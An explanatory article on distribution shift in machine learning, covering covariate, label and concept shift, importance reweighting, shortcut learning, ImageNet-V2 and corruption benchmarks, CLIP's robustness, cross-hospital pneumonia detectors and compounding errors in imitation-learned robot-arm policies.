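# Robustness of learned AI systems to changed conditions, and the case for reliability engineering in robotics

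## What distribution shift and reliability mean

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a machine-learning system's training data came from and the conditions in which the system is used. The system is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers until the function gives the right answers on a large set of examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the objects in them, or recordings of a person steering a robot arm through a task. Because nobody writes down the resulting rule, engineers cannot read it to predict what the system will do with an input unlike the examples. They have met this problem in medical image readers, speech recognisers, driverless cars and robots. It matters more in robots than in most software because a robot moves, and a wrong output can hurt someone.

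*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early account of distribution shift as a source of accidents, using the example of an imaginary cleaning robot. Harsh cleaning materials that worked well on factory floors could do a lot of harm in an office. If the office had pets, which the robot had never seen in training, it might try to wash them with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system in new conditions to often perform well, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. They included detection because these errors are often silent. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does poorly on noisy ones, yet often reports high confidence in its wrong answers.

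### Two distributions, two errors

Let x stand for an input, such as a camera image, and y for the correct output, such as the name of the object in the image or the right movement for a robot's arm. P(x,y) is the probability that a given pair turns up in training, and Q(x,y) the probability that it turns up in deployment, meaning real use. Call the learned system f, and let a loss function L score how bad each answer is (for a classifier, 0 if right and 1 if wrong). The expected error under each distribution is the loss averaged over all pairs, with each pair counted as often as it occurs:

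Error under P = Σ P(x,y) · L(f(x), y)

Error under Q = Σ Q(x,y) · L(f(x), y)

Developers cannot compute either sum exactly, since they have only a finite sample. They normally keep a random part of their data out of training and measure the error on it. Because these test examples came from P, this gives a fair estimate of the error under P, but not of the error under Q.

An invented example shows how much a system's test error can differ from its error in use. Suppose a hospital delivery robot has a camera system for spotting people that errs on 1% of daytime images and 40% of night images. If 99% of the training and test images were taken by day, the measured error is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 1.4%. If the hospital then runs the robot around the clock and half of the camera's images are taken at night, the error rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40%, or 20.5%. The system has not changed,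 but the night images it handles worst made up only 1% of the test set.

Without some assumption about how P and Q are related, no method can guarantee how well a model will perform in deployment. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows this with an unrealistic example. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs, and in deployment the pictures stay the same but every label flips, so that all "cats" now count as dogs. From the pictures alone, no method could distinguish this situation from one in which nothing had changed.

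Theorists therefore add assumptions and prove bounds. These usually state that the error under Q is at most the error under P, plus a measure of how far the inputs have moved, plus a measure of how much the relation between input and output has changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) identifies a defect in the last term. If deployment produces inputs in a region where training produced none, any relation between input and output there is consistent with the training distribution, so more training samples cannot narrow it down. Chen and Xia instead pair deployment inputs with training inputs, mostly near neighbours, and compare the outputs within each pair. This yields a bound that can be estimated from data, but it requires labelled examples from deployment. It also assumes a limit on how sharply the system's answer can change between neighbouring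 inputs, and the bound becomes looser as that limit is raised.

### What can change

P(x,y) equals P(x) · P(y|x), the frequency of each input times the chance of each output given that input. It also equals P(y) · P(x|y), the frequency of each output times the chance of each input given that output. Each standard type of shift changes one factor in one of these products and keeps the other factor fixed.

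In **covariate shift**, the inputs change but P(y|x) does not. For example, a household robot that learned to find mugs in daylight now works in the evening, when the images are darker but the same objects count as mugs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists several causes: hardware and software faults (such as a blurred camera, or a program that expects Celsius and receives Fahrenheit), weather beyond what the designers anticipated, and biased sampling, which is hard to avoid when some situations are too dangerous or expensive to record.

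In **label shift**, the frequency of outcomes changes while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays fixed. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) describes a case where preventive efforts make an infection rarer, but patients who have it show the same signs as before. A diagnostic system trained during the outbreak will then overestimate the probability that a patient has the disease.

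**Concept shift** changes P(y|x), so the same input now calls for a different output. When doctors revise the diagnostic criteria for a mental illness, for example, a patient record that used to indicate one diagnosis can indicate another. Physical wear can also cause concept shift. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drone whose motors slowly degrade, making its learned model of its own motion dangerously inaccurate. A household robot arm with a worn gripper would have the same problem, because the squeeze that used to hold a glass would now let it slip.

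Real changes usually combine several types of shift. A robot that moves from one family's kitchen to another's meets different lighting, a different mix of objects, and different views on where the plates belong. Distinguishing the types is still useful because they require different repairs. Unlabelled images from the new kitchen may be enough to deal with the lighting, but no number of them will show where the plates belong.

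### Reweighting and its limit

The classic remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the training examples. Suppose an input x has frequency p(x) in training and q(x) in deployment, and P(y|x) has not changed. Multiplying each training example's loss by q(x)/p(x) then turns the average loss under P into the average loss under Q, because dividing by p(x) cancels the input's training frequency. Developers can use the weighted average to estimate the deployment error, or minimize it during training to get a system better suited to deployment. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the method to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000.

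In the hospital corridor example, night images make up 1% of training and 50% of deployment, so each night image gets a weight of 50 and each daytime image a weight of about 0.5. Among 10,000 training images, the 100 from the night shift carry half the total weight. The estimate is right on average, but it depends heavily on those 100 images, and by the usual rule of thumb it is about as precise as one from 400 equally weighted images. Amodei and colleagues warned that unless the two distributions are close, the variance of a reweighted estimate is very large or even infinite. Practitioners reduce the variance by capping the weights or raising them to a power below one, which introduces some bias.

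The ratio is also unknown and has to be estimated. A common method mixes training inputs with an equal number of deployment inputs and trains a second classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's odds that an input came from deployment serve as that input's weight. This can work well for low-dimensional data. Photographs are harder because every pixel of every colour channel is a separate feature, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that even approximating the joint distribution was extremely challenging. The experiment varied the proportion of cats to dogs instead, which is much closer to label shift.

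Label shift is easier to correct because a list of outcomes is simpler than an image. Suppose a test flags 90% of infected patients and 10% of healthy ones, and in a new ward it flags 14% of everyone. If the signs of infection are unchanged, the true infection rate r must satisfy 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.14, which gives r = 5%. Developers can then reweight by outcome without modeling the inputs. The calculation fails if the new ward has a disease that was absent from the training data.

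Reweighting only changes how much existing examples count, so it fails whenever the training data lacks a kind of input that the system meets in use. If the hospital had collected no night images, p(x) would be zero for every night image and the ratio q(x)/p(x) would be infinite, but the data would contain no example to apply that weight to. A robot entering a stranger's home normally faces this problem, because some of what it sees there will have no counterpart in training.

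Even where the data overlap, reweighting assumes that P(y|x) has not changed. Amodei and colleagues called this assumption very strong and untestable, since checking it would take deployment labels that developers usually lack. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that the assumption is not enough even when it holds. Learning also requires that the training and deployment inputs be similar and that some available classifier do well on both. The paper constructs pairs of tasks that look identical from the training inputs, where reweighting greatly improves results on one task and makes them much worse on the other. Reweighting is therefore a sound tool for moderate shifts that are understood, but a poor basis for a safety claim about an unfamiliar environment.

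### Shortcuts

Learned systems can fail on changes that seem trivial to a person, in large part because they rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with a toy problem in which they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by position rather than shape.

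At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set from the same source cannot distinguish these rules, because all three score highly on it. Distinguishing them requires a test set deliberately built so that shape, position and pixel count no longer coincide. Collecting more data of the same kind does not reliably help, and Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcut opportunities. For example, most photographs of cows include grass, so a model trained on more of them could still rely on the grass.

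Robots learn shortcuts too. A policy is the learned program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a policy built on a large pretrained model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. They trained it further on a real arm with two sets of demonstrations, one pairing camera position A with one instruction and the other pairing camera position B with a different instruction. When they swapped the pairings, the policy's success rate was 0.2. With the camera at position A and the instruction that belonged to B, the arm carried out the task that went with A. The camera position had been enough to predict the task in training, so the policy did not need the instruction.

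Xing and colleagues measured how much the camera position reveals about the task on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). If two equally large sets of demonstrations share no camera positions or tasks, and camera position and task are independent within each set, the value is 4/(C + 4). Here C is the sum, in bits, of the variety of camera positions and the variety of tasks within each set. With one camera position and one task in each set, C is 0 and the value is 1. With four equally common positions and four equally common tasks in each set, C is 8 and the value falls to 1/3.

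Overlap between the sets lowers it further. Xing and colleagues tested this on the arm by adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions, which raised success on the swapped pairings from 0.2 to 0.75. Adding artificially generated views from the other camera position raised success to 0.55. But in simulation, going from two viewpoints to ten while giving each task its own viewpoint cut a smaller policy's success to zero, because each viewpoint again identified a task. The real-robot experiment was small, as the researchers acknowledge, but it shows that extensive pretraining had not protected π0 from this kind of failure.

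### Accuracy, robustness, reliability and safety

People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, and a good score on one then passes for evidence of another.

Accuracy is the share of right answers on a particular test. Robustness is how well performance holds up under distribution shift. A classifier that scores 99% on its test set and 70% in a new hospital is accurate on the test but not robust. One that scores 80% in both places is robust, though less accurate on the test.

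Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly over a stated time or number of attempts, under stated conditions. Engineers write these conditions down as an operational domain, the circumstances in which a system is designed and permitted to work. Hodge and colleagues stress that safety claims, too, apply only to that domain. They also point out that the training data may not cover the whole domain. In their example, a Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a traffic-sign detector for European roads, so the safety claims don't cover it. A rare European sign is a harder case because the claims do cover it, but the detector may never have learned it from only a few training images.

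Safety means keeping risk, the frequency and severity of harm combined, below a level accepted as tolerable. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adapts this definition from an international standard.

A robot can be reliable without being safe. For example, a hospital cart whose task specification omits patient safety could deliver 999 of every 1,000 meals on time, yet take blind corners fast enough to knock down a frail patient. Conversely, a household arm with weak motors and soft padding that halts whenever anyone comes within reach may never bruise anybody but finish only a third of its chores. However, halting may itself do harm if the robot is supporting a patient's weight or carrying urgent medicine.

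For this reason, Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should evaluate the whole robot and treat a learned component's accuracy as one factor. Failing to detect a pedestrian is disastrous if the planner relies on a single detector, but may not matter if a separate sensor stops the vehicle.

### Reliability over many steps

Household and hospital tasks are long. To clear a table, a robot has to find each object, reach it, grip it, lift it, carry it and put it down. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability r, and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability r multiplied by itself n times. For 50 steps at 99% each:

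0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

A robot that gets 99% of steps right will fail a 50-step task about 40% of the time. To complete the task 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.8% of steps right, or fail about once in 475 steps. This is one reason why a video of a single successful grasp is weak evidence that a robot can complete the whole task.

The calculation assumes that any failed step ruins the task. If the robot can detect a failed grip and try once more, with the same odds, the chance of failing a step falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 and the task succeeds 99.5% of the time. Recovery therefore greatly improves reliability, but the robot can't recover from silent errors because it doesn't detect them.

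The assumption that steps fail independently is the weaker one. One small mistake can put a robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where further mistakes become more likely. Failures also cluster by place. If every step succeeds in half of all homes, and each step succeeds 98% of the time in the other half, the average is still 99% per step. But a 50-step task always works in the first group and works about 36% of the time in the second. The overall success rate is 68%, higher than the 60% expected if every step succeeded independently 99% of the time, but no home has a 68% success rate.

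### How many trials it takes to show a low failure rate

Suppose a robot has completed n trials with no failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, that chance has to be 5% or less, and solving for n gives approximately

n ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, or roughly 300. More generally, n trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for samples above 30, as a caution against reports of zero complications. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations still cannot rule out a complication rate of about 3%.

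A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the 1% claim from about 300 to about 470. The amount of testing required also grows quickly as the target failure rate falls. Showing that a robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without an injury, which is 34 years for one machine running day and night, or about four months for a hundred machines. If the software changes during that time, the earlier hours may no longer count as evidence.

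All of this holds only if the trials resemble deployment. A delivery robot might never fail by day but fail on 40% of its night runs. After 300 successful daytime trials, the formula would put its failure rate below 1%, which is correct only for the distribution of daytime runs. If half of its runs in deployment were at night, the robot would fail one run in five.

The trials also have to vary the conditions that the claim covers. Three hundred successful runs in one kitchen are good evidence about that kitchen. If the claim is that the robot works in homes it has never seen, the sample size is the number of homes tested, and success in all of ten homes is still compatible with failure in about a quarter of other homes.

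## Image classifiers on new photographs and on X-rays from other hospitals

Image classifiers are the easiest learned systems to test under distribution shift. A new test needs only new labelled pictures, and a researcher can run hundreds of classifiers on them, whereas every robot trial needs a robot, a room and someone to reset the objects.

### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and for most of the 2010s it was the standard contest for image classifiers. Developers trained on 1.2 million of its images and compared their accuracy on a separate, fixed test set. By 2019 they had reused that test set for almost ten years, and nobody knew how much of the measured progress came from tuning to the same pictures.

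For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. Like ImageNet's makers, they took candidate images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and they used only photographs uploaded in a similar period. Crowd workers viewed grids of 48 images and selected those that belonged to a named category. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. For each category, the team drew ten images whose selection frequencies matched the spread among the original test images, and they removed wrong labels by hand. The resulting 10,000 photographs form ImageNet-V2.

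Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier fell from 83% to 72%. AlexNet, the 2012 network that helped make deep learning popular, fell from 56.5% to 44%. Chance cannot explain drops this large, because it moves a score on 10,000 images by only about one point. When any of a classifier's five best guesses could count as correct, the best model lost 6 points, equal to about five years of progress.

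Tuning to the old test set is an unlikely cause. If later classifiers owed their scores to it, they should have gained little on the new images. Instead the ranking hardly changed, and a straight line described the results:

New accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The network ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old images and 67.0% on the new ones, close to the 66.7% predicted by the line relating the two scores. Each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had imposed the same penalty on every classifier.

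The researchers suspected that the way images were selected had affected accuracy. From the same pool of candidates, they built two more correctly labelled test sets, with stricter rules about how many workers had to pick an image. On the strictest, which used the ten most often picked images in each category, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. Changing only the selection rule changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

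Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's selection frequency, so some images score too high by chance. This was more common among the high-scoring Flickr candidates than among ImageNet's images with the same scores. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images, but nobody had filtered the candidates, so more of them had low true selection frequencies and could reach a high score only by luck. With 40 workers per image, Engstrom and colleagues measured average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

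Most of the fall in accuracy, then, came from a slightly harder test set. It still counts as a failure of robustness, because humans were about equally accurate on both sets in an experiment that *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites.

### Graded damage to known images

It is hard to tell exactly how new photographs differ from the original test images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) avoids this problem by damaging the original images in known ways. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, including camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy image compression. Each is applied at five levels of severity, giving 75 damaged versions of the test set.

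Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided by the errors of a reference network, AlexNet:

Corruption error = (sum of the classifier's error rates over five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same five)

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 76.7, with 66 on fog and 89 on frosted-glass blur.

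On undamaged images, ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), but on damaged images it made roughly 77% as many. A stricter version of the score counts only the errors that the damage adds, by subtracting each network's error on undamaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in this stricter score between AlexNet and the ResNets, despite several years of rising accuracy.

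Developers are asked not to train on the benchmark's 15 corruptions, because it is meant to measure how a classifier copes with types of damage it wasn't trained on. Earlier work had found that training a classifier on one type of blur was not enough for it to cope with others.

### Effective robustness

A classifier that improves on ordinary photographs usually improves on shifted ones as well, so a higher score on a shifted test does not by itself show greater robustness. Taori and colleagues separated the two with a quantity they called effective robustness:

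Effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the ordinary test

The prediction comes from a curve fitted to standard classifiers, those developed without any special method for robustness. As an invented example, take the ImageNet-V2 line as the curve. Classifier A scores 75% on the original test and 68% on the new one. The line predicts 1.11 × 75 − 20.2, or about 63%, so A's effective robustness is +5 points. Classifier B scores 82% and 70%. The line predicts about 71%, so B's effective robustness is −1 point. B is still the better choice for labelling the new photographs, but A's developers have found a way to improve performance on them beyond what ordinary progress provides, and it might improve B too.

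A bad classifier can score well on effective robustness alone. A classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy under a shift, so a method that pushes a classifier towards guessing can raise its effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also checked whether a method raised accuracy on the shifted test itself. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, failed this check on a test made from neighbouring video frames. The adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 trained without the method.

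Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers, 86 of which used a robustness method, and most of these methods gave little or no benefit on natural shifts. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with success against artificial corruptions and −0.05 with resistance to adversarial images. One of the exceptions was a method that distorts the training images, which gained 11.2 points of effective robustness on a test of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Training against artificial damage can therefore help with a natural shift, but developers have to check each case.

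Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5. More data alone was not enough, since one network trained on 300 million images had no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

### When one accuracy predicts the other

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models to see how widely the straight-line relation holds. For 219 models on ImageNet-V2, the fit was almost perfect (R² of 0.996, where 1 means every point lies on the line). The fit was also close for satellite images taken in later years, and somewhat looser for wildlife cameras in new places. Changing the network's design, training for longer or adding more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

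Recht and colleagues had sketched how such a line could arise. Give every image a difficulty and every classifier a skill. The chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, a function that climbs from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, averaging over the images gives

Accuracy = Φ((skill − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

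Suppose σ is 1 in both test sets, and the average difficulty rises from 0 in the old set to 0.5 in the new one. A classifier with skill 1.2 loses 11 points, falling from 80% to 69%, and one with skill 0.5 loses 14, falling from 64% to 50%. These drops are similar to those on ImageNet-V2. Applying the inverse of Φ to the old and new accuracies gives two linear functions of skill, so plotting one against the other produces a straight line. Recht and colleagues offered this model only as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

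The sketch assumes that one number, skill, describes a classifier on both tests. This assumption fails if two classifiers reach the same score by relying on different features and the shift disturbs only some of those features. Miller and colleagues found what looks like such a case in slides of breast cancer tissue. Their models were trained on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another, which stained and photographed its tissue differently. Among models that scored 95% on slides like their training data, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. Strong artificial variation of the training images reduced it considerably but did not eliminate it.

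Adding simple random noise to small photographs also left only a weak linear relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy (R² of 0.44). When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relation can even reverse when noisy training data is combined with features irrelevant to the answer, so that the classifier with the better ordinary score does worse under shift.

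A developer can therefore use the line to predict performance only after checking, with labelled data from the new conditions, that it holds for that shift.

### CLIP and the variety of its training data

In 2021 a new kind of classifier scored well above the line. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish" and chooses the best match, so it needs no training on ImageNet's examples. On ImageNet-V2 it lost 6 points of accuracy, while most ImageNet models lost 12. Across several natural shifts, it cut the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted images by up to 75%. Radford and colleagues reasoned that a model not trained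 on ImageNet cannot exploit patterns found only there.

But CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the use of language in training, the use of written phrases at test time, and the training objective, which rewards the model for matching each image with its own caption.

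To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one model on these captions and another on the usual category labels, using the same images. Both models followed nearly the same line, and both were far less robust than CLIP.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the varied images but removed nearly all the language. They started with a network trained on about 15 million Flickr photographs without captions, then trained it to classify using 1.7 million of those photographs, each with a caption that named exactly one ImageNet category. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the same 15 million photographs with their full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust.

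The other possible explanations for effective robustness were also ruled out, leaving only the variety of the training images. Earlier experiments had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so dataset size is not the explanation. Different test phrases raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. Related training objectives gave little benefit on ImageNet's own images.

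This is good evidence, although Fang and colleagues identified variety as the cause largely by ruling out other explanations, without measuring it directly, and their own models were much less accurate than the full CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports their conclusion. It found that CLIP-type models were robust when trained on images from broad web collections, but not when trained on the captioned ImageNet subset. Further training on ImageNet reduced the robustness but did not remove it. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), however, found that CLIP beat standard models on natural shifts but generally not on the other shifts in its benchmark.

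Broad training data plausibly helps because it leaves fewer situations that are new to the model. CLIP's 400 million web images probably include many sketches, odd angles and cluttered rooms, so a test that is a large shift for an ImageNet model is a smaller one for CLIP. If this is right, the benefit should be smaller for images that are rare on the web, such as chest X-rays.

### Pneumonia detectors at three hospital systems

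Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a network that reads chest X-rays at one hospital also works at another. They used 158,323 X-rays, of which 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Software labeled the NIH and Mount Sinai images from radiologists' written reports, and curators labeled the Indiana images by reading the reports themselves. The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They never put the same patient's images in both the training and test data, and they used the Indiana images only for testing.

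They evaluated the networks by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
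| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at a single hospital did clearly worse at the other training hospital than at its own. Their drops at Indiana could have been due to chance, partly because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals fell from 0.931 on X-rays from those hospitals to 0.815 at Indiana, a drop too large to be explained by chance.

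The same network that scored 0.931 on the combined data scored only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images. The difference arose because pneumonia was much more common at one hospital: 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. In the combined data, over 90% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without it came from NIH. A rule that ignored the picture and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image achieved an AUC of 0.861. Recognizing the hospital was therefore a shortcut to a higher score on the combined data, but it didn't help on the images from Indiana.

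Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from the X-ray alone, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The network relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, since most regions of a typical NIH image were individually sufficient to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated inpatient X-rays from emergency ones without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients.

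This evidence does not prove that the pneumonia networks used the clue, so Zech and colleagues manipulated it. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the cases divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but was 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana estimates are too imprecise to firmly establish that the shortcut made the network worse there, but the experiment does establish that the large gain at the original hospitals did not carry over.

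Zech and colleagues set each threshold so that the network would catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening program might. On the combined test images from its two training hospitals, the network trained on both raised a false alarm on 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia. In Indiana it caught 38 of 39 cases but also flagged 77% of the X-rays without pneumonia, about 2,900 images. They set the Indiana threshold using Indiana's own labels, and a hospital that had just bought the system would not have such labels for its own X-rays.

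Differences in labeling may explain some of the gap. The Mount Sinai software counted a report as positive if it mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two sources were stricter. Part of the change between hospitals was therefore in the definition of the disease. This is a concept shift, and better image analysis would not have corrected it.

### Medical images since then

The gap persists in newer work, though its size varies. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, tested 41 models that outline brain tumours on scans from 32 institutions. The models did well at most sites but poorly at several, so a hospital cannot tell from the average result how well a model will work on its own scans.

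Smaller comparisons also found drops in performance. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of studies that tested models on both internal and external data, found that all six models did at least slightly worse on external data. The largest drops were often in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, the AUC of models that judge whether a breast mass is malignant fell by an average of 0.12 on two external datasets.

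A classifier's performance can also drop on X-rays from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over an overlapping but longer period.

Many developers never look for such drops. Only 18.8% of the studies covered by *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* tested their model on outside data, and none tested it against noise or a change of scanner or site. The review suggests that teams with stronger methods are more willing to run an outside test. If so, the typical drop is probably larger than the published ones.

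### Whether better scores make a system reliable

Suppose a developer closes one of these gaps. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, warns against concluding that the system has become reliable. It bases this on a study it funded at Stanford University, in which researchers evaluated more than 500 models that recognised animal species, cancer in medical images, or land use in satellite pictures. They scored each model on five measures:

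- accuracy on data like the training data
- accuracy on slightly shifted data
- ability to flag inputs unlike anything in training
- match between stated confidence and actual accuracy
- resistance to deliberate tampering

Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five properties. For example, adding edited copies of the training images made models more robust to slight shifts but did not clearly improve their detection of strange inputs or the accuracy of their confidence scores. CSET infers that a better test score might likewise not improve performance in real use, which nobody had measured.

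In the same study, starting from a model pretrained on other data, instead of from scratch, improved the measures of robustness together but slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. Models pretrained on both images and text did best. This fits Fang and colleagues' finding about varied data and suggests that some improvements are general. But pretraining alone doesn't guarantee robustness. Zech and colleagues' networks were all pretrained on ImageNet, and they still learned to use the hospital an X-ray came from as a cue.

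These tests are more useful for refuting a claim than for proving one. A low score on X-rays from an Indiana clinic shows that a classifier does not yet work there, which a high score on ImageNet-C cannot rule out. The National Academies similarly note that safety cases, the structured arguments engineers use to show that a system is acceptably safe, depend on operating conditions similar to those considered in the design. A hospital can check that similarity only with its own patients and scanners, and it needs enough sick patients in the sample. With 39 pneumonia cases, Zech and colleagues could only estimate that the AUC of their best network in Indiana was between 0.745 and 0.885, and a new scanner could make even that estimate out of date.

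## Robot-arm policies when the camera, the starting pose or the wording changes

A robot-arm policy can produce its own distribution shift, even in an unchanged room, because the arm's movements affect what its camera shows next. If the gripper stops two centimetres short of a cup, the next image shows that gap, and the policy has to act on it even if nothing like it occurred in training. An image classifier, by contrast, can misread one photograph and still read the next correctly, because its answers do not affect which photographs it receives.

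### Why small errors compound

Most VLAs learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the command sent at each moment. Training then adjusts the policy to predict the person's commands from the images, a method called behaviour cloning. Each command is one step, so a 20-second task at ten commands a second has 200 steps.

The usual theory of supervised learning assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation breaks this assumption, since the policy's own actions determine its later inputs. Let T be the number of steps, and ε the chance that the policy picks the wrong action in a situation that the expert would reach. If each step costs at most 1, then

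Expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of the task's length because one early mistake can cause many later ones. At any given step, the chance of a first mistake is at most about ε. In the worst case, that mistake puts the arm in a situation that no demonstration covered, and every later step goes wrong too. A first mistake at step t then results in T − t + 1 wrong steps. Adding up ε(T − t + 1) over all T steps gives roughly εT²/2, which is within the bound.

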